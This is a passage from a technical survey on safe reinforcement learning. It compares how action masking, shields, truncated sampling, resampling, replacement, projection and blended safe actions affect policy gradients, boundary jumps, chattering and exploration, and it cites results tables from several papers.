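A policy that can adjust its spread can do better by centring on 0 and narrowing its spread. If the spread is fixed, or a bonus for randomness keeps it wide, the problem can also appear at deployment, when engineers often switch off the randomness and execute the most probable action. For a truncated normal distribution centred beyond the limit, that action is the limit itself. In the example, the policy would execute 0.2 every time and lose 0.04, more than twice what it lost during training.

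### Masking discrete actions

With discrete actions, masking produces the same distribution as resampling but needs only one draw. The policy network gives every action a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Before the softmax, the mask replaces the scores of forbidden actions with a very large negative number, so their probabilities become practically zero and the other probabilities increase proportionally.

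*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020), the basic study of masking, proved that the gradient of the masked log-probability is a valid policy gradient. In its example, four actions have equal scores and the third is invalid. If the agent takes the first action and earns a return of 1, the gradient for the four scores is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). The unmasked probabilities would give (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25).

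The difference again comes from the normalizing term. If every valid action earns 1, the masked gradient averages to zero, as it should, while the unmasked gradient averages to (0.08, 0.08, −0.25, 0.08) and pushes the invalid action's score down. If every valid action earns −1, the unmasked gradient pushes that score up.

Huang and Ontañón tested masking on a small real-time strategy game where PPO had to learn to harvest resources. Invalid actions in this game break the rules but are not dangerous. Each action had to select a square containing a unit to command. Usually only two squares did, so a random choice of square was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.35% on the largest. The table gives average returns over four seeds. A return of 40 counted as solving the task.

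| Map | Best of four penalties | Mask | Mask with unmasked gradient | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties for invalid actions worked only on the smallest map, and the heaviest penalty, −1 per invalid action, failed even there. On the larger maps, most penalized agents learned to avoid invalid actions but not to harvest.

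The faulty gradient reached a surprisingly good final return and beat the correct one on the smallest map, where the agent learned to cross the map for extra resources. But the policy it trained changed far more between updates, and on the largest map it took 49% of the training budget to solve the task, compared with 18% for the correct gradient. The task was simple, so this is weak evidence that the error is tolerable elsewhere.

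The last column follows from the zero in the masked gradient. Training never directly lowers the score of a masked action, so the policy won't necessarily avoid it once the mask is removed.

### Masks as safety shields

Masking is still standard practice for discrete actions. Researchers in formal verification call the safety layer a shield. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model to compute the risk of every action in every state, and gives the learner a yes-or-no mask at each step. It trains the learner with a version of PPO that accepts these masks.

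Q-learning needs the mask both when the agent chooses an action and when the algorithm looks for the highest value in the next state, and Krasowski and colleagues apply it in both places. Gros and colleagues recommended this restricted search over projection, and it adds almost no computation when the list of actions is short. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lets Q-learning pick the best action its shield allows. Its shield relies on a model estimated from data that the agent is still collecting, so the agent sometimes has to explore beyond the allowed actions to improve the shield, which reduces safety somewhat.

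A fixed mask is not enough if the requirement is probabilistic, for example that the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state stays below 5%. Whether a risky action is acceptable then depends on how much of that 5% remains. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds this remaining risk budget to the state. With each action, the agent also chooses a budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, may not exceed the current budget, and no state's budget may be lower than the lowest risk achievable from that state.

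Suppose the risk budget is 5% and an action leads, with probability 0.1, to a state where the lowest achievable risk is 30%. That state uses up 3 percentage points of the budget. The other outcomes have a combined probability of 0.9, so if they share the remainder equally, each has a budget of at most 2.2%. The action is allowed only if the risk from each of them can be kept within that limit.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses actions using only the augmented state meets the safety requirement, both during and after training. The best such policy is close to the best safe policy for the original problem, and how close depends on how accurately the shield estimates the lowest risks. The method needs a finite number of states and a known model of the safety-relevant dynamics, which rules out most continuous control problems.

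### Truncating a continuous distribution

Stolz and colleagues extended masking to continuous actions with their distributional mask, which samples from the policy's distribution truncated to the safe actions. Starting from a safe action, the sampler picks a random direction, draws a new point from the policy's density along the safe part of that line, and repeats. It takes N³ steps for N action coordinates, so a robot with six joints needs 216 steps per action.

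They derived the gradient with the normalizing term but could not differentiate the integral for their safe sets, so in the experiments they treated it as a constant. This is the faulty gradient described above. They acknowledge the resulting bias and suggest it may explain the mask's slightly worse convergence.

The mask still did reasonably well under PPO in the experiments that also tested the ray and generator masks. It averaged −14 on the obstacle task, between those two masks and far above random replacement. On the two quadrotors it roughly matched the others, at −0.23 and −0.66. Stolz and colleagues left it out of the Walker2D experiment because it took about 170 times as long as PPO without a filter. The ray mask took 2.7 times as long and the generator mask 1.6 times.

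Later work by three of the same researchers, *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, puts the missing term back. It reports that the earlier shortcut severely degrades performance, and that accurate estimates gave significant improvements on three benchmark tasks. For a safe box, everything has a closed form, including the draw itself:

a = F⁻¹( F(l) + y (F(u) − F(l)) ).

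l and u are the limits of one coordinate, F is the policy's cumulative distribution and y is a random number between 0 and 1. In the running example, this replaces 44 draws with one. For other convex sets, the method estimates Z from the largest box inside the set and the smallest box around it. With two coordinates, the inner box gets three quarters of the weight and the outer box gets the rest. The method covers non-convex and disconnected sets with many small boxes, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. To sample from a set that is not a box, it tries a limited number of ordinary redraws and then switches to the random walk.

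SAC also needs the slope of the executed action with respect to the policy's centre. The paper suggests writing an accepted draw as the centre plus random noise and differentiating that. This gives a slope of exactly 1, but it ignores that moving the centre changes which noise values are accepted. In the running example, raising the centre by 0.1 raises the average executed action by only about 0.011. The closed-form draw gives the right slope, so it is the better choice wherever the safe set is a box.

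### Making safe draws more common

Hung and colleagues keep plain resampling and train the policy to need fewer draws. The learner records each rejected draw as a step that left the system's state unchanged and gave the agent a fixed penalty. Accepted draws go into a separate memory, so the designer can choose how much of each kind to use per update.

The penalty weight is hard to set, so the policy and critic take it as an extra input and train on random values. In tests on HalfCheetah and Ant, versions with a fixed weight did not achieve both a high return and a high share of sampled actions that were permitted.

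They prove that the best policy for the original problem remains the best in this modified one, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The running example breaks this assumption because no reward is above zero. Without a penalty, an agent that proposed only unsafe actions would collect zero forever and beat almost every safe policy. A designer with negative rewards has to shift them or make the penalty outweigh them. An exact critic would also assign the same value to all unsafe actions, as with any fixed penalty, so the method relies on accepted draws and on the smoothing of a learned critic.

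The table shows the percentage of the trained policies' draws that were permitted.

| Task | Projection with penalty (DDPG) | Frank-Wolfe | FlowPG | Hung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 97 | 78 | 78 |
| Ant | 41 | 99 | 83 | 100 |
| Communication network | 0 | 92 | 98 | 94 |
| Bike sharing, five stations | 13 | 84 | 68 | 77 |

At an acceptance rate of 78%, resampling needs about 1.3 draws per action. Frank-Wolfe often proposed more permitted actions, but resampling needed between 100 and 100,000 times fewer projections than most of the other methods. On HalfCheetah, it produced a million actions in 57 seconds, while the others took 180 to 254 seconds. These constraints are quick to check, and extra draws would add more time if every check required a long simulation.

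### What a replacement teaches

Replacement gives all unsafe proposals in a state the same expected result, so an exact critic has no slope anywhere in the unsafe region. Krasowski and colleagues describe replacement as a modified environment in which an unsafe proposal earns the average reward of the replacement action. Projection gives the same result only to unsafe proposals that lie on the same projection line or map to the same corner.

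A stochastic policy can still learn from the difference in reward between its own safe actions and the replacement. In the running example, moving the centre inward from 0.8 raises the probability of a safe draw at a rate of 0.18 per unit. This increases the expected reward only if safe draws receive more reward than the replacement. The table gives the gradient for the first coordinate's centre, counting only the immediate reward. Negative values move the centre towards the safe set.

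| Correction rule | Second coordinate centred on −0.4 | Second coordinate centred on 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| Resampling, full gradient | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Random safe action | +0.01 | −0.14 |
| Fallback controller (stop) | +0.12 | −0.03 |

At first the policy's own safe actions earn about −0.92, because the second coordinate is far from its best value of 0.5. The fallback, stopping, earns −0.25, so the agent learns to choose unsafe actions that trigger it. Once the second coordinate reaches its best value, the policy's own safe actions earn −0.11. A random replacement earns −0.86, so it now acts like a penalty and pushes the centre inward about 30 times as hard as projection does.

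Under replacement, the policy learns the second coordinate slowly because only the 2.3% of proposals that pass the filter give information about that coordinate's value, whereas every proposal does under projection. This reduces the gradient for the second coordinate from 1.8 to 0.04. A poor replacement therefore teaches the policy to avoid triggering the filter, but the policy must already produce some good safe actions to learn from.

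A shield that improves during training creates another problem. *RECREG* (2026) trains a task policy together with a backup policy that takes over when the shield intervenes. Early in training, the shield may let through some unsafe actions that earn high rewards. According to the paper, the task policy can then get stuck proposing those actions unless the learning update includes a correction. This is probably because, once the shield blocks the actions, the critic gets no new data that would lower their values.

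Some methods keep part of the information in the rejected proposal. Krasowski and colleagues describe one that draws several new actions near the proposal, executes the closest safe one, and calls the fallback only if none is safe. In another method, the agent ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

### The first benchmark of all three approaches

The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues was the first to test replacement, projection and masking on the same tasks, and it ranked replacement best overall. On the pendulum, with ten seeds for each version, almost every combination reached the same reward, so the quadrotor task is more informative. The table shows the average reward of trained quadrotor policies when the learner stored the proposed action. The figures in brackets are the share of steps on which the filter intervened.

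| Algorithm | Projection | Random safe action | Fallback | Masking | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.31 (47%) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.43 | −0.86 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.34 (46%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| TD3 | −0.25 (26%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.16 | −0.90 |

Random replacement also beat projection with SAC (−0.15 against −0.20) and with DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning (−0.05 against −0.09). It averaged −0.18 over all five algorithms, compared with −0.24 for projection, but the ranking depends on the algorithm. Random replacement did worse than projection with continuous PPO, and masking did best with TD3. For the continuous algorithms, "masking" meant coordinate rescaling, which fits a quadrotor's safe set poorly.

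The running example suggests that random replacement did well here because a random action is usually bad in a balancing task. Receiving one therefore discourages the agent from proposing unsafe actions. Another disadvantage of projection, observed by Krasowski and colleagues, is that it often takes the system to a state with few safe actions left. After several unsafe proposals in a row, hardly any remain.

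A constant penalty for each intervention helped most where the agent otherwise had too little reason to avoid having its actions replaced. With the fallback controller, the penalty raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.19 under discrete PPO, from −0.26 to −0.20 under TD3 and from −0.21 to −0.17 under SAC. It lowered the reward only under continuous PPO, from −0.27 to −0.31.

The choice of stored action mattered even more for PPO. When the learner stored the random replacement instead of the proposal, discrete PPO fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and the filter had to intervene on 82% of steps. Off-policy TD3 stayed at −0.18. This supports the advice to store the proposal with on-policy algorithms. The evidence on which replacement action to execute is less settled. The fallback did worse than random safe actions with discrete PPO, TD3 and SAC, but Krasowski and colleagues cite a study of energy systems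 in which the fallback did better.

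## Handling jumps at the constraint boundary

Engineers use "discontinuity" for both kinks and jumps. At a kink, the executed action changes continuously but its slope changes abruptly. At a jump, a tiny change in the proposal or the state causes a large change in the executed action. Kinks do little harm beyond the vanishing gradient described earlier. Jumps can destabilize both learning and the machine's motion, but some tasks cannot be solved safely without a jump.

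### Where kinks and jumps come from

With projection onto a convex set, the executed action can have kinks but not jumps as the proposal changes, because two corrected actions are never further apart than the two proposals were. In the running example, the kink is at a₁ = 0.2, where the first executed coordinate stops following the proposal. Walter and colleagues note that both projection and the ray mask have kinks at the edges of the safe set.

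A fallback controller produces a jump. If the fallback is to stop, the layer executes a proposed a₁ of 0.20 unchanged but replaces a proposed 0.21 with 0. Projection can also jump if the safe set is not convex. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle that it can pass on either side, and every steering angle between −0.3 (right) and 0.3 (left) radians leads to a collision. Projection then changes a proposed angle of 0.01 to 0.3 and one of −0.01 to −0.3.

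For the same car, the executed action can jump when only the state changes. Suppose the policy always proposes driving straight on, and the unsafe angles shift to the right as the car moves left. The nearest safe angle is then about 0.3 when the car is slightly left of the centre line and about −0.3 when it is slightly right of it.

With several constraints, a jump can also come from the way the filter combines them. *Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets* (2024) studies a filter that enforces only the currently active barrier, and notes that abrupt changes in the filter's constraints generally make its output discontinuous. Suppose a vehicle is 0.20 from a wall ahead and 0.21 from a wall to its left, and the agent proposes a speed of 1 towards both. With a gain of 1, a filter that enforces only the barrier for the nearer wall executes (0.20, 1). If the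 distances were swapped, it would execute (1, 0.20). With a time step of 0.1, the vehicle alternates between these two kinds of command and hits the left wall on the third step. A filter that enforces both barriers executes (0.20, 0.21), and swapping the distances changes this only to (0.21, 0.20).

Finally, the filter's optimization problem may have no solution. Suppose a robot drives at speed 1 towards a round obstacle of radius 0.5 whose centre is 1 ahead, and the filter can change only the robot's sideways speed. The barrier is the distance to the obstacle, with a gain of 1. If the robot is 0.1 to the left of the centre line, the filter requires a speed of at least 4.9 to the left, and if it is 0.1 to the right, at least 4.9 to the right. On the centre line, no sideways speed is enough, because moving sideways does not at first increase the distance.

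| Correction rule | When the proposal changes | When the state changes |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, convex safe set | kinks | usually continuous if the set changes continuously |
| Projection, non-convex safe set | jumps | jumps |
| Barrier filter | kinks | can jump if constraints conflict or switch |
| Coordinate rescaling | smooth | continuous if the limits change continuously |
| Ray mask | kinks | continuous if the set and its centre change continuously |
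| Fallback controller | jumps | jumps |

Because resampling is random, we look at how the distribution of executed actions changes. For a Gaussian policy, that distribution changes smoothly as the policy's mean moves, even though its density drops to zero at the constraint boundary.

Control theorists usually want the filter's output to be Lipschitz in the state, which is stronger than continuity and means that the action changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state. Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023), in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers*, point out that the standard safety proof for barrier filters relies on this property. They also discuss a known counterexample in which the output is not Lipschitz, even though the objective and constraints are smooth and some actions satisfy the constraints with a margin.

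*Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) obtains the property by assuming that the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent. Slack variables ensure this independence automatically, but they can compromise safety. A controller without the property can still be safe. Mestres and colleagues describe systems in which the controller switches on only at the edge of a convex set, yet the motion is well defined and never leaves the set.

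### What a jump does to the learning signal

In environment-side training, a jump in the executed action usually creates a step in the critic's values. A neural network smooths the step into a steep slope that points towards the better side, but its steepness depends more on the network than on the task. In policy-side training, the gradient does not account for the step, because the correction Jacobian describes only small changes on one side of the jump.

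The log-probability gradient accounts for jumps, but its estimates are noisier. Suppose that passing the obstacle on the left earns 1 and passing on the right earns 0, and that the policy is a normal distribution centred on straight ahead with a standard deviation of 0.1. Moving the centre to the left raises the expected reward at a rate of 4.0, and the estimate of this rate from a single sampled action, with the average reward subtracted, has a standard deviation of 3.0. Halving the policy's standard deviation doubles both the rate and the standard deviation of the estimate. If the reward equalled the steering angle instead, the estimate would have a standard deviation of 1.4 however narrow the policy was. Updates near a jump can therefore become more erratic as the policy narrows.

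The relative noise is worse when the policy is mostly on one side. With the centre at 0.2, only 2.3% of draws go right. The gradient is then 0.54 and the standard deviation 3.5, so it takes 42 draws to bring the noise in the average down to the size of the gradient, compared with two for the smooth reward.

Jumps in the state affect the critic through its targets, which contain the value of the next state. An optimal policy normally switches from left to right where both are equally good, so the value has a kink there but no jump. A filter instead switches where the two safe actions are equally close to the proposal. If one side is much better for the task, the value jumps as well.

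### Chattering

Chattering is a rapid oscillation near a constraint boundary, in which the policy drives the system towards the boundary and the filter keeps pushing it back. Suppose a vehicle's policy always commands speed 1 towards a wall, with a time step of 0.1. The filter rejects any step that would leave the vehicle less than 0.1 from the wall, and its fallback backs away at speed 1. Starting 0.25 from the wall, the vehicle moves to 0.15, backs up to 0.25, and repeats this forever. If the fallback stopped the vehicle instead, it would stay at 0.15. A barrier filter would slow it gradually.

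Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, measured chattering on a small real drone. A fixed controller commanded the drone to fly back and forth over 1.5 m to each side, while the filter confined it to 0.75 m. With a standard predictive filter, which minimizes only the current correction, the drone oscillated by an average of 16.3 cm near the limits. These rapid changes can also threaten safety, because the engineers may not have accounted for them when fitting the drone's model and error bounds.

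Their remedy simulates the policy for the next M steps and minimizes all the corrections it would need:

Σ w(j) ‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖², for j = 0 to M − 1.

Here xⱼ is the simulated state, uⱼ is the planned safe action, and the weight w(j) = 0.85ʲ makes later corrections count for less. With M = 10, the oscillation shrank to 3.6 cm. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 steps.

| Filter | Rate of change of the commands | Total size of corrections | Corrected steps |
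|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | – | – |
| M = 1 (standard) | 30.3 | 2.96 | 76 |
| M = 1, with a penalty on changing commands | 15.9 | 2.67 | 299 |
| M = 5 | 13.7 | 2.51 | 175 |
| M = 10 | 6.2 | 2.03 | 194 |

The longer horizon replaces a few large corrections with many small ones. In simulation, solving the problem took about 60% longer with M = 10. The same method also reduced chattering on a simulated cart-pole for policies already trained with PPO and SAC, even though the filter's model was very accurate.

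None of these tests trained a policy with the filter in place. During training, more corrected steps would mean more states with action aliasing. As with gatekeeper, the simple log-probability gradient would also no longer be exact, because the filter simulates the policy. Training with the filter may itself reduce chattering. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* links chattering to policies that are unaware of the filter, and a policy trained with the filter can learn to avoid overrides that reduce its reward.

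### When the policy has to jump

In some tasks, not every jump can be removed. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) prove that some constrained tasks have no safe continuous policy. They call a policy bifurcated if its action changes abruptly at certain states, as when a car switches from passing an obstacle on the left to passing on the right.

In the proof, the possible starting states form a loop around the obstacle, like a rubber band around a post, and every trajectory must reach a goal region without holes by a fixed time. Under a Lipschitz policy and Lipschitz dynamics, neighbouring starting points lead to neighbouring positions at every later moment, so the loop of positions moves and stretches but never tears. The loop would have to pass through the obstacle to end up in the goal region, where it could shrink to a point, so at least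 one trajectory must collide or fail to arrive in time.

If the starting states do not surround the obstacle, a safe continuous policy may exist, but it may have to pass the obstacle on the same side from every start. A car starting on the right, for example, might have to take a long detour to the left. A second theorem shows that such a policy cannot match an optimal solution that uses both sides if the optimal trajectories form a loop that cannot shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle.

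Zou and colleagues trained policies without a safety layer to steer a simulated car around an obstacle. Their method, MUPO, outputs a mixture of several normal distributions with a probability for each. At deployment it executes the centre of the most probable distribution, so its action can jump when another becomes more probable. They mainly compared it with DSAC, a variant of SAC with a continuous policy.

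MUPO and the continuous policy earned similar returns and seemed safe when evaluated from random starting points. The researchers also started the car at the centre of the road and 0.01 m to either side. MUPO avoided the obstacle from all three positions, but the continuous policy steered too little near the point where it changed from steering left to steering right, and it violated the constraint. The dangerous starting positions covered less than a centimetre, so random tests would almost never find them. On a real mobile robot, a continuous policy hit an obstacle when the robot started from the middle, while the bifurcated policy avoided it from every position tested.

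With a safety layer, the theorems apply to the policy and the correction rule together, since both determine the action the machine receives. If the policy is continuous and the correction rule is Lipschitz in both the proposal and the state, the combination is also continuous. If the filter also guarantees safety, then from some starting points the robot will not reach the goal in time. It may stop in front of the obstacle, as in the barrier-filter examples discussed earlier. Projection onto the two separate ranges of safe steering angles can produce the missing jump, but it chooses the side closest to the proposal, regardless of what the task requires. A policy that can switch sides itself is better suited to make that choice because it learns from the reward.

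### Blending in a safe action

Cao and colleagues try to remove the jump that a fallback controller causes. Their method, AutoSafe, executes a weighted average of the policy's proposal and a prepared safe action:

ã = (1 − λ)a + λa_safe.

The weight λ depends on the state. It is 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at the edge. If the policy is a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the executed action is also normally distributed for λ < 1, with

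mean (1 − λ)μ + λa_safe and covariance (1 − λ)²Σ.

Near the constraint boundary, the policy therefore moves towards the safe action and explores less. As long as λ is below 1, the correction Jacobian is (1 − λ) times the identity matrix, so the gradient weakens in every direction but does not disappear in any.

The weight follows the curve

λ = (exp(p(1 − Δ)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1),

where Δ is a safety margin that runs from 1 deep inside the region to 0 at the edge. The sharpness p is an extra output of the policy network, which learns it between 1 and 25. At p = 1, the safe action gets half the weight at a margin of 0.38. At p = 25, it gets half the weight only at 0.028, so the learner can sharpen the blend almost back into a switch. In the cart-pole experiments, p rose when the safe controller's target was further from the task's target.

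The experiments compared AutoSafe with SimplexRL, which uses the same safe controller but switches to it abruptly. Both used SAC and five random seeds. In the table, a threshold of 0 means the safe controller takes full control only at the edge of the region from which it can recover. With a higher threshold, it takes full control earlier.

| Task | Threshold | Return, AutoSafe | Return, SimplexRL | Violations, AutoSafe | Violations, SimplexRL |
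|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0 | 478 | 385 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | 0 | −131 | −124 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 0 | 498 | 143 | 1.0 | 53.6 |
| Quadrotor | 0.5 | 741 | 18 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Quadruped robot | 0 | 3,485 | 1,559 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Quadruped robot | 0.5 | 2,015 | 1,881 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Quadruped robot | 0.75 | 1,479 | 1,970 | 0 | 0 |

AutoSafe's advantage is clearest on the quadrotor. On the quadruped, it depends on the threshold, and the difference at a threshold of 0.5 is well within the variation between seeds. Abrupt switching did slightly better than AutoSafe on glucose control. A barrier filter did badly on the quadrotor and quadruped, but Cao and colleagues report that its optimization problem often had no solution near the boundary and that more tuning might help.

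In a separate cart-pole experiment on the critic, the safe controller steered the cart to position 0, while the task rewarded a position 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m away. With abrupt switching and a target 0.1 or 0.2 m away, the share of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, just as the critic's error rose sharply. With blending, the policy's reliance on the safe controller kept falling. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the sudden changes that switching causes in the data.

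That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the jump, because AutoSafe also intervenes earlier, reduces noise near the edge and lets gradients through. Abrupt switching does not always ruin learning. In the car experiments of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, described earlier, the fallback filters also took over abruptly, and SAC still learned well.

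### What blending gives up

A weighted average of a safe and an unsafe action can be unsafe. In the running example, suppose the safe action is to stop. At p = 1 and a margin of 0.5, λ is 0.38, and the proposal (0.8, −0.4) becomes about (0.5, −0.25), which still breaks the limit a₁ ≤ 0.2. To meet the limit, λ, the weight on the safe action, would have to be at least 0.75.

Cao and colleagues do derive a weight that limits the probability of an unsafe action, assuming that the safety margin is a linear function of the action. With μ_Δ and σ_Δ as the mean and standard deviation of the proposal's margin, and β set by the permitted risk, let L = μ_Δ − βσ_Δ. If L is negative, the smallest sufficient weight is

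λ* = −L / (Δ_safe − L),

where Δ_safe is the safe action's margin. In the example, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a permitted risk of 5%, this gives 0.85. The executed a₁ then averages 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 5% of draws exceed the limit.

AutoSafe does not use this formula during training because its inputs are hard to estimate reliably. It keeps only the general shape, a weight that rises as the margin shrinks, so the 5% bound does not apply. The remaining protection is a hard rule that gives the safe controller full control when the monitor detects an imminent violation. In the experiments, the monitor checked only the state. Adding a check on each proposal gives a stronger guarantee, but the jump returns whenever a proposal fails the check.

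AutoSafe gives up little safety assurance compared with abrupt switching, since both depend on the same safe controller and region, but it gives up a great deal compared with a filter that certifies every executed action. In their main comparison, Cao and colleagues report zero violations for the quadrotor and the quadruped at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0, both tasks averaged one violation, perhaps because a single control step can carry the system past the boundary before the monitor reacts.

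### Smooth maps and rare interventions

A map that leaves safe proposals unchanged may have to jump at the constraint boundary. Walter and colleagues tested this trade-off with two versions of the linear ray mask under SHAC. The smoother version, used in their main experiments, remaps every proposal around the centre of a fitted zonotope. The other version changes only unsafe proposals. It projects the proposal onto the boundary, continues in the same direction to the far side of the safe set, and uses the midpoint between these two boundary points as the centre.

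If the action is a single number between −1 and 1 and the limit is a ≤ 0.2, this midpoint is −0.4. The second version leaves a proposed action of 0.20 unchanged but changes 0.21 to −0.14. The table shows average returns over ten seeds.

| Task | Remaps every proposal | Remaps only unsafe proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −8 | −8 |
| Quadrotor | −251 | −432 |
| Energy management | −8,793 | −79,594 |

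The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on the quadrotor or the energy task. Walter and colleagues conclude that smoothness appears to matter more for learning than keeping interventions rare. However, SHAC is especially vulnerable to jumps because its gradient through the filter cannot reflect them, so the result may not hold for PPO or SAC.

The two versions also use different centres on tasks with several action coordinates, which could explain part of the gap. Projection also leaves safe proposals alone, but it has no jump on these convex sets. On the quadrotor it scored −333, between the two masks, which suggests that the jump caused part of the gap. On the energy task it scored about −89,000, no better than the mask with the jump, so the smoother mask's large gain there probably came from something else, such as the smaller gradients discussed earlier. The pendulum is the cleanest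 test because it has a single action coordinate, so both versions can find the exact centre. Their returns were equal, and the smoother mask converged in about 27,400 steps, compared with 30,200 for the other, a difference well within the uncertainty.

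## How the rule changes exploration

An agent discovers better actions by varying its proposals, but it observes only the results of the actions that reach the machine. The correction rule can shrink this variation, shift it or remove it. The rule also affects which states the agent visits, and so what else it can learn.

### The same noise under each rule

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* defines the distribution of executed actions as

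π_exec(B | s) = π({a : Φ(s, a) ∈ B} | s).

The probability of executing an action from a set B is the probability of proposing any action that the filter maps into B. In the running example, suppose the policy draws a₁ from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.3, and ignore the outer limits of the box. The table gives the mean executed a₁, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last column gives the same results for a policy centred on the best action, 0.

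| Correction rule | Policy centred on 0.8 | Policy centred on 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.80 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Euclidean projection | 0.20 (0.02) | −0.05 (0.24) |
| Coordinate rescaling | 0.08 (0.18) | −0.40 (0.18) |
| Resampling | 0.09 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.22) |
| Fallback controller (stop) | 0.00 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.20) |
| Random safe action | −0.39 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.28) |

When the policy is centred on 0.8, projection sets the first coordinate to exactly 0.2 in about 98% of steps. The second coordinate keeps its full spread, so the agent still explores along the boundary but rarely tries actions inside it. The fallback removes the variation in both coordinates, because stopping is always (0, 0). A random safe action gives the widest spread, but most of that variation is unrelated to the action the policy proposed.

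Rescaling keeps 60% of the spread wherever the policy is centred. This is clearly more than projection keeps at 0.8, but less than it keeps deep inside the safe set, where projection leaves the noise unchanged. At 0.8, however, the rescaling figure includes draws above 1, a quarter of the total, which the formula would send past the safety limit. A real policy must therefore bring its outputs into the box before rescaling. If it does so by clipping them, a quarter of the executed actions land exactly on 0.2 and the spread falls to 0.14. A one-to-one rule can therefore still concentrate actions at the boundary if the step before it is not one-to-one.

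### What the critic can learn from the data

In policy-side training, the critic learns from executed actions, so it can estimate how the return depends on a₁ only if a₁ varies. If the critic fits a straight line to noisy returns, the number of records it needs for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the square of the spread in a₁. With the policy centred on 0.8, projection needs about 60 times as many records as rescaling and about 20 times as many as resampling. The slope of the line shows whether a better action lies just inside the boundary. Projection therefore gives the critic the least data about the direction that the correction Jacobian also removes.

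In environment-side training, the critic's inputs keep their full spread of 0.3 under every rule. Projection still gives nearly all of them the same a₁, so more data only makes the critic's flat region more accurate. Under random replacement, repeating the same unsafe proposal produces rewards that vary with a standard deviation of about 0.3 from the first coordinate alone, and the critic has to average out this noise.

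### Entropy that never reaches the machine

Some algorithms directly reward the agent for varying its actions. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) derives one of them, SAC, from a procedure that provably converges to the best policy for reward and entropy combined, within a given set of policies. If the filter is treated as part of the environment, the policy chooses proposals, so the agent earns a bonus for varied proposals even when the filter turns them all into the same action.

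SAC implementations commonly adjust the entropy bonus to keep the entropy near −1 per action coordinate. A normal distribution reaches that value with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If such a policy is centred on 0.8, fewer than one draw in a billion is safe, so projection executes 0.2 practically every time. The algorithm meets its exploration target even though the executed first coordinate almost never changes.

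The entropy bonus can still help the agent explore. With a fixed weight on entropy, widening the policy's distribution barely reduces reward while the proposals are unsafe, because the filter executes the same action for all of them. The policy therefore spreads out until some sampled actions fall inside the safe set, and those samples provide new information.

Under resampling, the designer can reward the entropy of the executed actions instead. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* gives a closed form for a normal distribution cut off to an interval. With only an upper limit, it becomes

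H = ½ log(2πeσ²) + log Z − uφ(u)/(2Z).

Here u is the distance from the centre to the limit in standard deviations, negative if the centre is unsafe. φ is the standard normal density, and Z is again the probability of a safe draw. In the example, the proposals have an entropy of 0.21 wherever the centre is. The executed actions have an entropy of −0.22 when the centre is at 0 and −1.20 when it is at 0.8. A bonus for the entropy of executed actions therefore pulls the centre back towards the safe set, while a bonus for the entropy of proposals has no effect on it.

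The paper tested both versions with PPO and SAC, in ten runs each. One version used the truncated distribution's log-probabilities and entropy, which were exact for box-shaped safe sets and approximate for polytopes. The other used the original proposals' values. On two navigation tasks with several obstacles, both algorithms struggled or failed to learn with the proposals' values. On the quadrotor task, these values again led to failure with box-shaped safe sets, but with polytopes, PPO did slightly better with them than with the approximations. The experiments changed the entropy and the log-probability together, so the normalizing term missing from the gradient may explain much of the difference.

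A learner can also mix the two kinds of entropy. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) executes projected actions, but its critic's target averages over the policy cut off to the safe set, as if the filter resampled. In the running example, that target would use actions spread around 0.09, while projection executes 0.2. The target includes the entropy of the safe actions, but the policy update rewards the entropy of the raw proposals. The printed target also subtracts the entropy, where SAC would add it, which may be a misprint. The method still scored well on 26 Atari games. However, those games have few discrete actions, and the method also learns from existing game data, so the scores are weak evidence of how this mismatch affects continuous control.

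### Which states the agent visits

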